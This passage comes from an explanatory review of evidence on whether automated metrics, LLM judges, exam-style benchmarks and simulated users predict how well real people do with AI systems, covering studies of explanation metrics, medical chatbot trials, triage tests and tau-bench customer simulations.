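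Lage and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they treated one proxy as the truth and looked for the best model, using either that proxy on a small number of cases or a different proxy on 1,000 cases. The right proxy could do better despite the smaller number of cases, which is another example of the trade-off between noise and bias. However, the simulated people always gave the correct value for each case. Because real people make mistakes, a real study would need more cases or more people to get the same advantage.

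### Heatmaps with and without people

Biessmann and Refiano (2021), in *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans*, compared an automated metric with people's performance on the same task. They studied *saliency methods*, which score each pixel of an image by how much it contributed to a model's prediction. The model classified photographs of faces as happy or angry. They hid all but the highest-scoring pixels and asked 62 people to name the emotion at each of ten steps, as the visible share rose from 5% to 60%. For the automated metric, they gave the same masked pictures to the model and measured how well it predicted the emotion.

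People's accuracy ranked the three methods clearly, with guided backpropagation first, layerwise relevance propagation second and the plain gradient last. The differences were largest when about 15% of pixels were visible and disappeared once people could see nearly half of the picture. The automated metric gave no consistent ranking, and at some steps the plain gradient scored highest.

The paper's full title claims that metrics with and without humans "are not correlated", but three methods are far too few to estimate a correlation between methods. The experiment does show that the metric did not detect a difference that was obvious in people's results. The study used one model, one task and ten photographs, so the ranking of the methods might change with other models, tasks or photographs.

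The automated metric also measures something different from the experiment. It tests whether the visible pixels are enough for the model to recognise the emotion, while the experiment tests whether they are enough for a person. If a method highlights the outline of a smile, people will do well even if the model was relying on something else. The human ranking is therefore probably the better guide for a developer who wants to help people label faces, but a developer who wants to know why the model made a mistake has less reason to follow it.

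### A leaderboard for explanations

Schuff and colleagues tested metrics used for HotpotQA, a dataset and public leaderboard on which developers were competing. HotpotQA systems answer questions from Wikipedia articles and select the sentences that support each answer, which serve as the system's explanation. The leaderboard ranks systems by joint F1, which combines how closely the answer and the selected sentences match those of human annotators.

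Schuff and colleagues took the predictions of ten real systems and built five artificial systems from the answer key. One artificial system gave correct answers with random sentences as support, and another gave correct answers and cited every sentence it had. Each of 75 crowdworkers rated one system's output on 25 questions, so every system had five raters. They rated whether the answer was correct, whether the explanation helped them decide this, and whether it helped them understand how the system reached its answer. At the end they rated how usable the system was and how much mental effort it took.

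Most τ values between metrics and ratings were below 0.5. Joint F1's moderate correlation with how well people felt they understood the system was among the better results. Some of the weakness is probably due to noise in the ratings. Each crowdworker saw only one system, so a system that happened to get five generous raters would look better than it was, and such errors pull correlations towards zero.

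In the same study, the metrics for answers matched human ratings much better. Schuff and colleagues ran a factor analysis, which groups measures that tend to vary together. All four metrics for the correctness of answers fell into the same group as people's ratings of correctness. No metric for explanations was as closely linked to any one rating, and joint F1 fell into a group with no human ratings. Noisy raters alone are therefore unlikely to explain the poor results for explanations. A more likely reason is that a factual answer can usually be judged by whether it matches the answer key, but an explanation can be helpful without consisting of the sentences that an annotator picked.

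Schuff and colleagues also tracked the correlation between joint F1 and the ratings over time, using a moving 12-month window of system submissions. The correlation fell from moderately positive to low, and for some ratings it became negative. Goodhart's law predicts such a decline when developers compete on a score.

This evidence is weak, though, because each window contains only a few of the ten real systems. With five systems there are ten pairs, so τ changes by 0.2 if a single pair switches order. Later systems may also have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had tuned a system to the metric. There is better evidence that joint F1 was never a very good measure of how people rated the explanations.

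Other studies of explanations agree. Schuff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Kayser and colleagues of written explanations for answers about images, in which the best of ten metrics had an average Spearman correlation of 0.29 with people's ratings. In a study by Clinciu and colleagues from the same year, the best of 11 metrics reached 0.39. People's ratings of clarity and informativeness in that study correlated with each other at 0.82, so the ratings were not just noise.

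### LLM judges

Many of these older metrics measure how much a text overlaps with a reference written by a person. LLM judges need no reference and can follow written instructions, so the poor results above are only weak evidence against them. Their accuracy seems to depend a great deal on what they judge. The judge in *EUDAIMONIA* applied a rubric and agreed with annotators nearly as often as they agreed with one another.

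*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a much harder task, predicting which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. These figures correspond to Kendall's τ values of about 0.2 and 0.54.

Baig and colleagues built the benchmark by having a language model write 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

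Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgements that researchers had revised after discussion and were strongly confident about. They then required a gap of at least two points between the scores and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals, with each pair labelled with one researcher's preference. Scores from researchers outside that discussion gave the same preference for 77% of the 85 pairs that Baig and colleagues could check.

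The comparison between 60% and 77% therefore applies only to pairs where an expert had a firm opinion. For a typical pair of proposals, there was hardly any shared human judgement for a model to match. The discussion transcripts help explain why. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they disagreed on how to weigh a proposal's importance, tractability and novelty. Discussion can correct a misreading, but researchers who value different things may never agree, even if neither is mistaken.

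A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%, because its score has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. Fable 5 scored narrowly above that range, and all the other models were within it. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about 60% on average. Some further evidence suggests that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. It scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at the maximum, and it improved in much the same way when it scored proposals one at a time. Still, the 12-point difference is only 11 pairs.

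Baig and colleagues also tested models released after Fable 5, such as Anthropic's Opus 5. These newer models did not clearly do better, and all of them had scores consistent with guessing. The lowest score of any model was about 41%, but on a benchmark of this size that could be bad luck rather than a sign that the model's preferences are the opposite of the researchers'. These results don't support assuming that a judge will match experts better just because its underlying model is more capable.

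Some of the judges' errors were systematic. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, models changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The benchmark averages over both orders, but a company that always shows its judge the old chatbot's reply first would get a biased comparison. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they were instructed not to focus on this. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' justifications relied mainly on how well they answered it, compared with 5% when they answered different questions. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points in a test of only 18 pairs.

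This last result suggests that part of the gap comes from how people set up the judge, and that a small set of human judgements can reveal which part. Showing models some of the researchers' earlier preferences was a less reliable remedy, helping some models but not others. The models' justifications often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A judge that relies on such rules could match the ten researchers better without having learned to recognise a good proposal.

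### When the experts may be wrong

A model that was better than the researchers at predicting which projects would succeed could lose points on TASTE for disagreeing with them. Baig and colleagues use preferences because the quality of safety research often can't be checked directly, and they describe agreement with researchers as a proxy for one part of research judgement. Preferences are a sensible choice if the aim is to replace some of the feedback that researchers now give each other, which also consists of opinions.

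Labels can also come from people who had more information than the judge. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) built SoundnessBench, which tests whether models can tell if the method in a research proposal is sound. It contains 1,099 real proposals, labelled using reviewers' comments. A reviewer who has read the finished paper may have noticed problems that were not visible in the proposal, and it would be unfair to penalize a model for missing them. Ho and colleagues therefore also had experts judge 327 proposals after seeing only the proposals themselves.

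Researchers can use results instead of opinions when results are available. Baig and colleagues cite studies that measured research taste by the results of later experiments, and others that used citation counts. A model could do well on a test based on experiments and badly on TASTE, because choosing experiments that work is a different skill from predicting what safety researchers will like. For the health chatbot, the comparable result is what patients do after reading the reply.

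## Experiments that measured what people do with a system

To find out whether a metric predicts user outcomes, researchers have to give people a task they can fail at and measure how well they do. Such experiments are expensive, but a few studies have evaluated the same system with both a user experiment and a cheaper test.

### Predicting an AI and deciding with it

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, showed people photographs of 24 plates of food. For each plate, a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients, and explained its answer. Some explanations gave as examples four pictures of plates that the AI treated as similar. Others were closer to a rule and listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong on six of the 24 plates, in one case mistaking churros with chocolate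 for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

The researchers ran two experiments with different people. In one, 183 people saw the true fat content of each plate and predicted what the AI would decide, a simplified task that researchers often use to test explanations. In the other, 102 people decided for themselves whether the plate was that fatty. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations of both types, 19 saw recommendations alone, and 18 had no AI. The table compares the people who saw explanations.

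| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred examples | 62% | 37% |
| Preferred ingredient lists | 38% | 63% |
| Correct with examples when the AI erred | 40% | 63% |
| Correct with ingredient lists when the AI erred | 41% | 48% |

People preferred the examples in the prediction task, but most preferred the lists when they made the decisions, even though they caught more of the AI's mistakes with the examples. The prediction experiment gave no sign that either type of explanation would help people catch more mistakes than the other. The preference for lists was only just statistically significant, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

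A designer who followed the preferences from the prediction task would have chosen the examples, which worked better when the AI was wrong. That seems to be luck, since the prediction experiment did not measure how well people decide.

The AI did help people, who were right 46% of the time without it, 68% with its recommendations and 74% when they also saw explanations. But the AI alone was right on 75% of the plates, so a person who accepted every recommendation would have done about as well. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two types of explanation, because people did slightly better with the lists when the AI was right (81% against 78%). Taken at face value, the four accuracy figures for the two types imply that people would be more accurate with the lists if the AI were wrong less than one time in six. Which type is better may therefore depend on how often the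 AI is wrong, which can't be learned from people's preferences.

Buçinca and colleagues explain the flip in terms of mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer had to study the explanation, so they preferred the type that was easier to study, and they rated the lists as slightly more demanding. People making their own decisions could ignore the explanation. The researchers suspect that these people found the lists tiring to check and accepted the recommendation instead, and that they may have thought the AI more competent because its explanations took more thought. This fits the pattern of errors, but the researchers asked about mental effort only in the prediction experiment, so it remains a guess about the people who made decisions.

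A further study with 11 people gives the explanation some support. They made the same decisions while saying their thoughts aloud, and eight of them preferred the examples, like the people in the prediction task. If only 37% of people preferred examples when making decisions, at least eight of 11 would do so about 2% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people study them. But these participants were mostly graduate students, and the earlier ones were online crowdworkers, so the difference could also come from who took part. If the researchers are right, this is a problem for user studies in general, because thinking aloud is a standard way to find out how people use a product and could change how they use it.

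### A trial of medical chatbots

The trial by Bean and colleagues is much closer to the health chatbot case. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, with conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case.

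Members of the British public then played the patient. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three LLMs (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants chose a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

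The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models and asked them the same questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up at each step.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

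The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people with chatbots, which works out to the control group naming one in at most about 48% of responses.

Participants left out much of the information the model needed. Bean and colleagues read a random sample of 30 conversations and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of those 16, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. One person with the gallstones scenario did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

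In the brain haemorrhage scenario, two people told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The model told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as an extreme case of inconsistency, but only the person who got the right advice had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is an important warning sign. A doctor would probably have asked the other person about it.

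Participants often left a relevant condition out of their answers even when the model had mentioned it. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, and participants named 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have been right about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

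The scoring may exaggerate these losses. A response counted as correct if any condition it named was on the doctors' list, which favours a model that names many possibilities over a person who names one. The choice between five courses of action does not have this problem, and the drop there was smaller. The models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases on average, while participants using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their case was. The result on courses of action is probably more important for a company deciding whether to release a chatbot, because what patients do next matters more than whether they can name their illness.

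### Did the exam scores predict any of this?

Bean and colleagues also tested the three models on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions and compared the scores with participants' accuracy for each model and scenario. The exam score was higher than participants' accuracy in naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and higher than their accuracy in choosing a course of action in 26.

The exam scores overstated participants' results and were largely uncorrelated with them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a condition, but fewer than 20% of the participants using that model got the matching scenario right. Conversations in which another LLM played the patient didn't predict participants' results well either.

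This comparison is limited by its small samples. Some conditions had very few exam questions (only six for tinnitus), so noise may have lowered the correlation. Most of the variation was between medical conditions, and three models are too few to show whether MedQA can rank chatbots. The study is therefore decent evidence that MedQA scores don't show which conditions patients will handle badly, but much weaker evidence on whether a chatbot with a higher score is better for patients. A model's performance on its own may not carry over to conversations, since Command R+ was the worst of the three at naming a relevant condition on its own but mentioned one most often in conversation. That order could be chance, because the margins of error in the conversations are about 6 points either way.

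### Turning exam questions into conversations

MedQA questions differ from the scenarios in both content and format, so it is hard to say how much of the gap came from the users. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) removed the difference in content by giving people 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning directly from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test for language models. Online participants answered them with the help of either GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per question but could write what they liked, and they earned a small bonus for each right answer.

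The researchers tested the models alone in two ways. When a model had to reply with a single letter, as on many leaderboards, its accuracy differed from that of people using it by an average of 21 percentage points. The average difference fell to 10 points when the model could reply in free text and the researchers extracted its answer. The answer format therefore accounted for about half of the 21-point gap.

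A large gap remained even with free answers, where the correlation between the model's accuracy on a question and its users' accuracy was only about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculated that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if users had been as accurate as the model on each question, so the limited number of answers per question can't explain the low figure.

A benchmark is implicitly based on the assumption that the user passes on the question nearly word for word, the model answers, and the user submits that answer. A language model classified only 34% of the conversations as following this pattern. When people using GPT-4o got a question wrong that it always got right alone, it had given them the right answer in only 36% of the conversations. In the others it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a related question and left out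 something important.

In *ChatBench*, most of these failures happened before the model gave its answer. In the medical trial, participants also often went wrong after it answered. One likely reason for the difference is that a clear answer to a multiple-choice question is easy to copy, while a patient who gets two or three possible diagnoses has to choose between them.

Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes. People using Llama did better than Llama alone on 44% of the questions and worse on 39%. When people first tried a question without help, using the chatbot then led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to replace only 10% of their right answers with wrong ones. So a benchmark can be a poor predictor of how well people will do with a system, even when the system helps them a lot.

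For a company choosing between two models, the most important result is probably the gap between their scores. GPT-4o beat Llama by 25 points when the models answered alone. When people used them, the gap was 9 points if they went straight to the chatbot and 5 points if they had tried the question themselves first. The better model on the benchmark was also better with users, but by a much smaller margin, which matters if it costs much more to run. A single pair of models doesn't show how often a benchmark ranks models correctly, and this pair was easy to rank because the benchmark scores were so far apart.

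### A trial with beginners in a laboratory

Language models also do very well on tests of biological knowledge. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether the models help beginners do practical work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading LLMs of the time. The participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks.

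In the group with LLMs, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the group without them. The difference was not significant, but only nine people succeeded in total, so this was a weak test. The group with LLMs had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, and a later analysis of all the tasks together estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit.

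### Old models and invented patients

Bean and colleagues published their trial in February 2026 but collected the data between August and October 2024. *ChatBench* also used GPT-4o, as its stronger model. These systems are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are not reliable estimates of what patients get from a chatbot now. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks, but said it was unclear whether the gains would carry over to users.

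A better chatbot could plausibly reduce both kinds of loss by asking about the missing symptoms and making one clear recommendation instead of listing several possibilities. But the test in which models read the full scenarios would barely detect this improvement. The 2024 models already named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, so a new model could gain at most about 5 points, however much it helped its users. The age of the models is therefore a good reason to doubt that chatbots still fail to help patients, but a much weaker reason to trust the tests that failed to reveal the problem.

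Some later trials found large benefits. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial from 2026, gave half of its 68 students access to an LLM. Those students picked the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. In one case, about a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with the LLM got the diagnosis right and none of the others did.

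Experienced users can still trust a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 doctors who each worked through 16 skin cases. The invitation did not tell them that the model's answer would be wrong in some of the cases. Their accuracy rose overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

Both trials had encouraging results, but their participants were doctors and medical students, who already know which symptoms matter. Most participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues did not know this, and much of their trouble came from it. A good result with doctors is therefore not strong evidence that patients would do well with the same model.

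Another objection is that nobody in that trial was ill. Someone in real pain might leave out more details than a person paid £2.25 to act out a scenario, or might take much more care, so it isn't obvious which way this biases the results. Bean and colleagues used invented cases to limit the risk to participants, and suggested more realistic tests once chatbots do well on these.

Google has since tried a chatbot with real patients. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* (2026), 98 people at a clinic in Boston talked to it up to five days before a doctor's appointment, while doctors followed the conversations. The chatbot's suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the doctors never had to stop a chat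 for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six conversations.

This is useful evidence that such a chatbot can work with real patients under supervision. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the chatbot made patients better off. These patients had also already booked an appointment, so they had already decided whether and how urgently to seek care, a decision that people in the British trial got wrong most of the time.

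There still seems to be little direct evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's health advice or go to a doctor. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a 2026 review, found ten studies on assessing symptoms and managing one's own care. Most of their evidence came from people's own accounts of how they used chatbots and what they thought of them. The studies of this decision mostly recorded what people said they intended to do, rather than what they did.

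### When an exam makes a system look worse

In the medical trial, the chatbots did better in tests without users than they did in use. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026 for consumers with health questions, suggests that this isn't always so, and that a company therefore can't treat an exam score as an upper limit on how well a chatbot will do in use.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how good ChatGPT Health is at triage, which means judging how urgently a case needs care. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, and the researchers presented each in 16 versions, for 960 responses. In 52% of the responses to emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the clinicians thought necessary.

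According to the news site DHInsights, OpenAI objected that people are meant to use the product in a conversation, adding details in reply to follow-up questions. The researchers acknowledged this, but pointed out that their cases gave the product clear and standardised information. Real patients can answer questions, but as the British trial found, they also leave out details that a clinician would include in a test case.

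Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, looked at how the test produced its score. The test's prompt required the model to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department immediately). It also required the model to use only the information in the message and not to ask questions.

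The researchers wrote their own version of an asthma emergency and gave it to five newer models, 25 times in each of two formats. When the models had to choose a letter, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times out of 25, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended it every time. The other two, both Claude models, recommended emergency care every time in both formats. The exam format therefore made three of the five models look dangerous, although they gave the right advice in their own words.

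An earlier version of the paper concluded that natural conversation improves triage. The researchers then ran a more careful test with the original 60 cases and six models, and found the opposite. They varied the wording of the case (the original prompt or a rewrite in a patient's voice with the same facts) and the form of the answer. The table shows the share of answers to clear emergencies that were not urgent enough, and the share of answers to all 60 cases that were within the accepted range.

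| Wording and answer | Emergencies judged too mildly | Correct on all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 17% | 82% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35% | 81% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50% | 79% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 21% | 84% |

On the emergencies, free-text answers looked much worse than single-letter answers. But every free-text answer that counted as too mild was classed as C, which meant seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one case, the patient had symptoms of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, but gave no test results. The models typically said to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Two LLM judges had to reduce this advice to one letter based on its main recommendation, and they often chose C.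 When the models had to pick a letter for the same message, they picked the more urgent D every time.

About 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers rated 20 of 23 as safe and often disagreed with the test's answer key. Fraile Navarro and colleagues have withdrawn the general claim that natural conversation rescues triage. They also say they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it, because the models gave a new response in each format.

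The headline figure of 52% also comes from very few cases. Emergency care was the only acceptable answer in just four of the 60 cases, two about asthma and two about diabetic ketoacidosis. Each of the four had 16 versions, which produced 64 responses. Of these, 33 were too mild, and 28 of those 33 were about asthma. The many versions show how ChatGPT Health handles these four cases, but they provide little evidence about emergencies in general.

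This doesn't refute the original result, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues had no access to ChatGPT Health and instead tested ordinary models through an API, the connection developers use to send prompts directly to a model. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical prompts to seven systems through both the API and the chat product, and found that accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API.

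The replication with the original cases also used only one of the 16 versions of each case. In that version, ChatGPT Health itself had underestimated the urgency of one of the four emergencies. The 52% may partly reflect real weaknesses that appeared only in the other versions, for example when the message included something misleadingly reassuring.

A company can't correct for all this by subtracting a fixed amount from an exam score. The score may need to go up or down depending on the case, the model and the answer format, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

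Neither triage study included patients. If a model tells someone to check their glucose and come back, the outcome depends on whether they own a meter, whether they report the reading and what they do about it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with several turns, in which the model can question a scripted patient before anyone scores its advice. That would be a fairer test of the model, but it would not show whether real patients could answer the questions or would delay seeking care.

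## Simulated users compared with real ones

Testing a chatbot with people is slow and expensive, so many developers now use a language model as a *simulated user*. The model gets a description of someone with a problem and talks to the system under test as that person. This is a harder test than an exam question because the system has to find out what the user wants. But a simulated user is still a proxy for real users, and researchers have only recently begun to check it by giving people the same tasks.

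### How a simulated customer works

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a widely used test of this kind for customer service *agents*, which are language models that can take actions as well as talk. The agents look up and change records for an invented shop (115 tasks) or airline (50 tasks). One of the shop tasks goes like this:

1. The simulated user receives an instruction. She is Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts.
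2. The agent receives the shop's rules and a set of tools for reading and changing its database. It does not see the instruction.
3. The two models exchange messages until the simulated user ends the conversation.
4. A program compares the final database with the one correct result, in which the agent has returned the water bottle and changed nothing else. It also checks that the agent's messages contain both amounts. The agent scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise.

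Yao and colleagues revised each instruction until only one final database was correct, so an agent can be graded by checking the database, without anyone judging the conversation. This check can miss some mistakes. For example, an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the shop's rules but can get full marks.

Because both models vary their wording, one attempt at a task can succeed and the next can fail. GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of its attempts at the shop tasks, but its chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight attempts was below 25%.

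### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues repeated their medical trial with GPT-4o in place of the participants. They told it that it had no medical knowledge and should use everyday language, keep its messages short and not invent symptoms. It went through each of the ten scenarios ten times with each of the three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

| | Chatbots alone | Simulated patients | Real participants |
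|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3% | 57.3% | under 44.2% |

On medical conditions, the simulation was too optimistic, but it came much closer to the results with real users than the test without a user did. On courses of action, it was no closer than that test.

The simulated patients also varied far less than people. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did. The ten were runs of one model with one prompt, and a company would have learned almost as much from a single run.

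Bean and colleagues then checked whether the simulation showed which scenarios real people found hard. For courses of action, the regression slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the three chatbots. A slope of 0.33 means that people did 33 points better on a scenario that the simulated patients always got right than on one that they always got wrong. That would be quite useful if it were reliable, but each slope comes from only ten scenarios, and the margins of error ranged from ±0.25 to ±0.38. For medical conditions, all three slopes were zero or slightly negative, so the simulation did not indicate which conditions people would fail to recognise.

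### Customers in four countries

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested τ-bench's simulated customers in two ways. The first test kept GPT-4o as the agent on all the shop tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. The agent succeeded 67.0% of the time with Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. A developer who switched simulators between two tests could easily mistake that 9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

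They then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Most groups had about 40 participants, who did four tasks each. To choose the 18, they had GPT-4o play both agent and customer five times on each candidate task. They sorted the candidates into six levels by number of successes, from zero to five, and took three from each level.

Their main measure is a *calibration error*, the average gap between the agent's success rate with people and its success rate with simulated users:

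calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

At level i, hᵢ is the success rate with people, sᵢ is the success rate with the simulated user, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations about tasks at that level. On tasks where the agent never succeeded with the simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants, a gap of 30.8 points. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%, a gap of 21 points. Across all six levels, the calibration error for Americans was 15.1.

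The calibration error can be large even when the average success rates match, because gaps in opposite directions do not cancel. With speakers of Standard American English, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the calibration error was still 11.7. With speakers of African American Vernacular English, the agent succeeded 39.4% of the time and the error was 20.3.

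The difference in success between these groups remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. They compared White speakers of one dialect with Black speakers of the other, based on self-reports, so dialect may not be the whole cause. Whatever the cause, a simulator that produces one success rate for everybody can't be accurate for both groups, because their rates differ by 11 points.

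### A comparison of 31 simulators

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three different people on each. The agent was GPT-5.2. The researchers also ran the tasks with 31 language models as the customer.

The agent succeeded with 63.6% of the people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding as much as 77.8% of the time. It did worse with four models trained specifically to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models being bad at following complicated instructions.

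Simulated customers seem to make the agent's job easier. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were very short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% of its messages contained a polite phrase, compared with 15% of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, GPT-4o gave its details in full sentences and finished in three turns. A person doing the same task typed little more than a name and a postcode, didn't know which order it was, and needed eight turns. When the agent made a mistake, people were more likely to complain, while simulated customers tended to suggest another approach.

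More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers. Zhou and colleagues scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely it matched people. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 73.3 and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.9. The best model scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.9 when compared with each other.

A simulator with a low score on this index can still be useful. Some of the index's measures are crude, such as counting dashes as a sign of formal writing, and a simulator can write unlike a person but still predict how often the agent succeeds. MiniMax-M2.5 scored only 67.4, but its calibration error was 8.8 points, not much more than the 6.9 points between groups of people. Calibration error probably matters more than the index score to a company that only wants to know the success rate.

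### The disagreement about hard tasks

Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent did much better with people than with simulated customers on the hardest tasks they tested. One would expect the opposite if simulated customers make the agent's job easier.

One likely reason is *regression to the mean*. Items picked for doing extremely badly on a noisy test will usually do better on the next one, even if nothing has changed. Some of the tasks that failed five times out of five probably did so by chance.

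The results in the τ-bench paper make it possible to estimate the size of this effect. If all the shop tasks were equally hard, GPT-4o's average of 61% would give it only a 2% chance of eight successes in a row. The actual figure was close to 25%, so the tasks must differ a great deal. Suppose that their true success rates follow a beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. The two figures then give parameters of about 0.86 and 0.54, and a task with x successes in five runs has an expected true success rate of

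(0.86 + x) / 6.4

| Successes in five runs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated rate used for sorting | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| Expected rate in new runs | 13% | 29% | 45% | 60% | 76% | 92% |

So even if people behaved exactly like the simulated customer, the agent should succeed with about 13% of them on the "0%" tasks, a little less than half of the 30.8% that Seshadri and colleagues found. Regression to the mean can't explain the result on the "60%" tasks, where the expected rate stays at 60% but the agent succeeded with only 39% of people. But with only three tasks at each level, an unusual selection of tasks could account for some of the remaining gap at both levels.

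Seshadri and colleagues reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulated customer to be less polite, and 11 tasks moved to a different level. Under the beta distribution above, about 11 would also be expected to move if someone repeated the five runs without changing the prompt, though Seshadri and colleagues took the movement as evidence that measured difficulty depends on the prompt.

The noise also inflates the calibration error. With three tasks per level and groups of this size, even a simulator that matched people perfectly would have an expected error of roughly 10 points. The error of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English is therefore little evidence that the simulation misrepresents them. The error of 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English is well above what noise would produce. Bad sorting is unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups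 worked on the same 18 tasks.

Zhou and colleagues sorted their tasks by the average result over all 31 simulators, so luck affects the sorting much less. Averaging also makes the habits of any one simulator matter much less. If a single simulator misreads an instruction in the same way every time, the task will look impossible, while different people will misread it in different ways or not at all. The all-or-nothing results of Bean and colleagues suggest that this kind of repetition is common.

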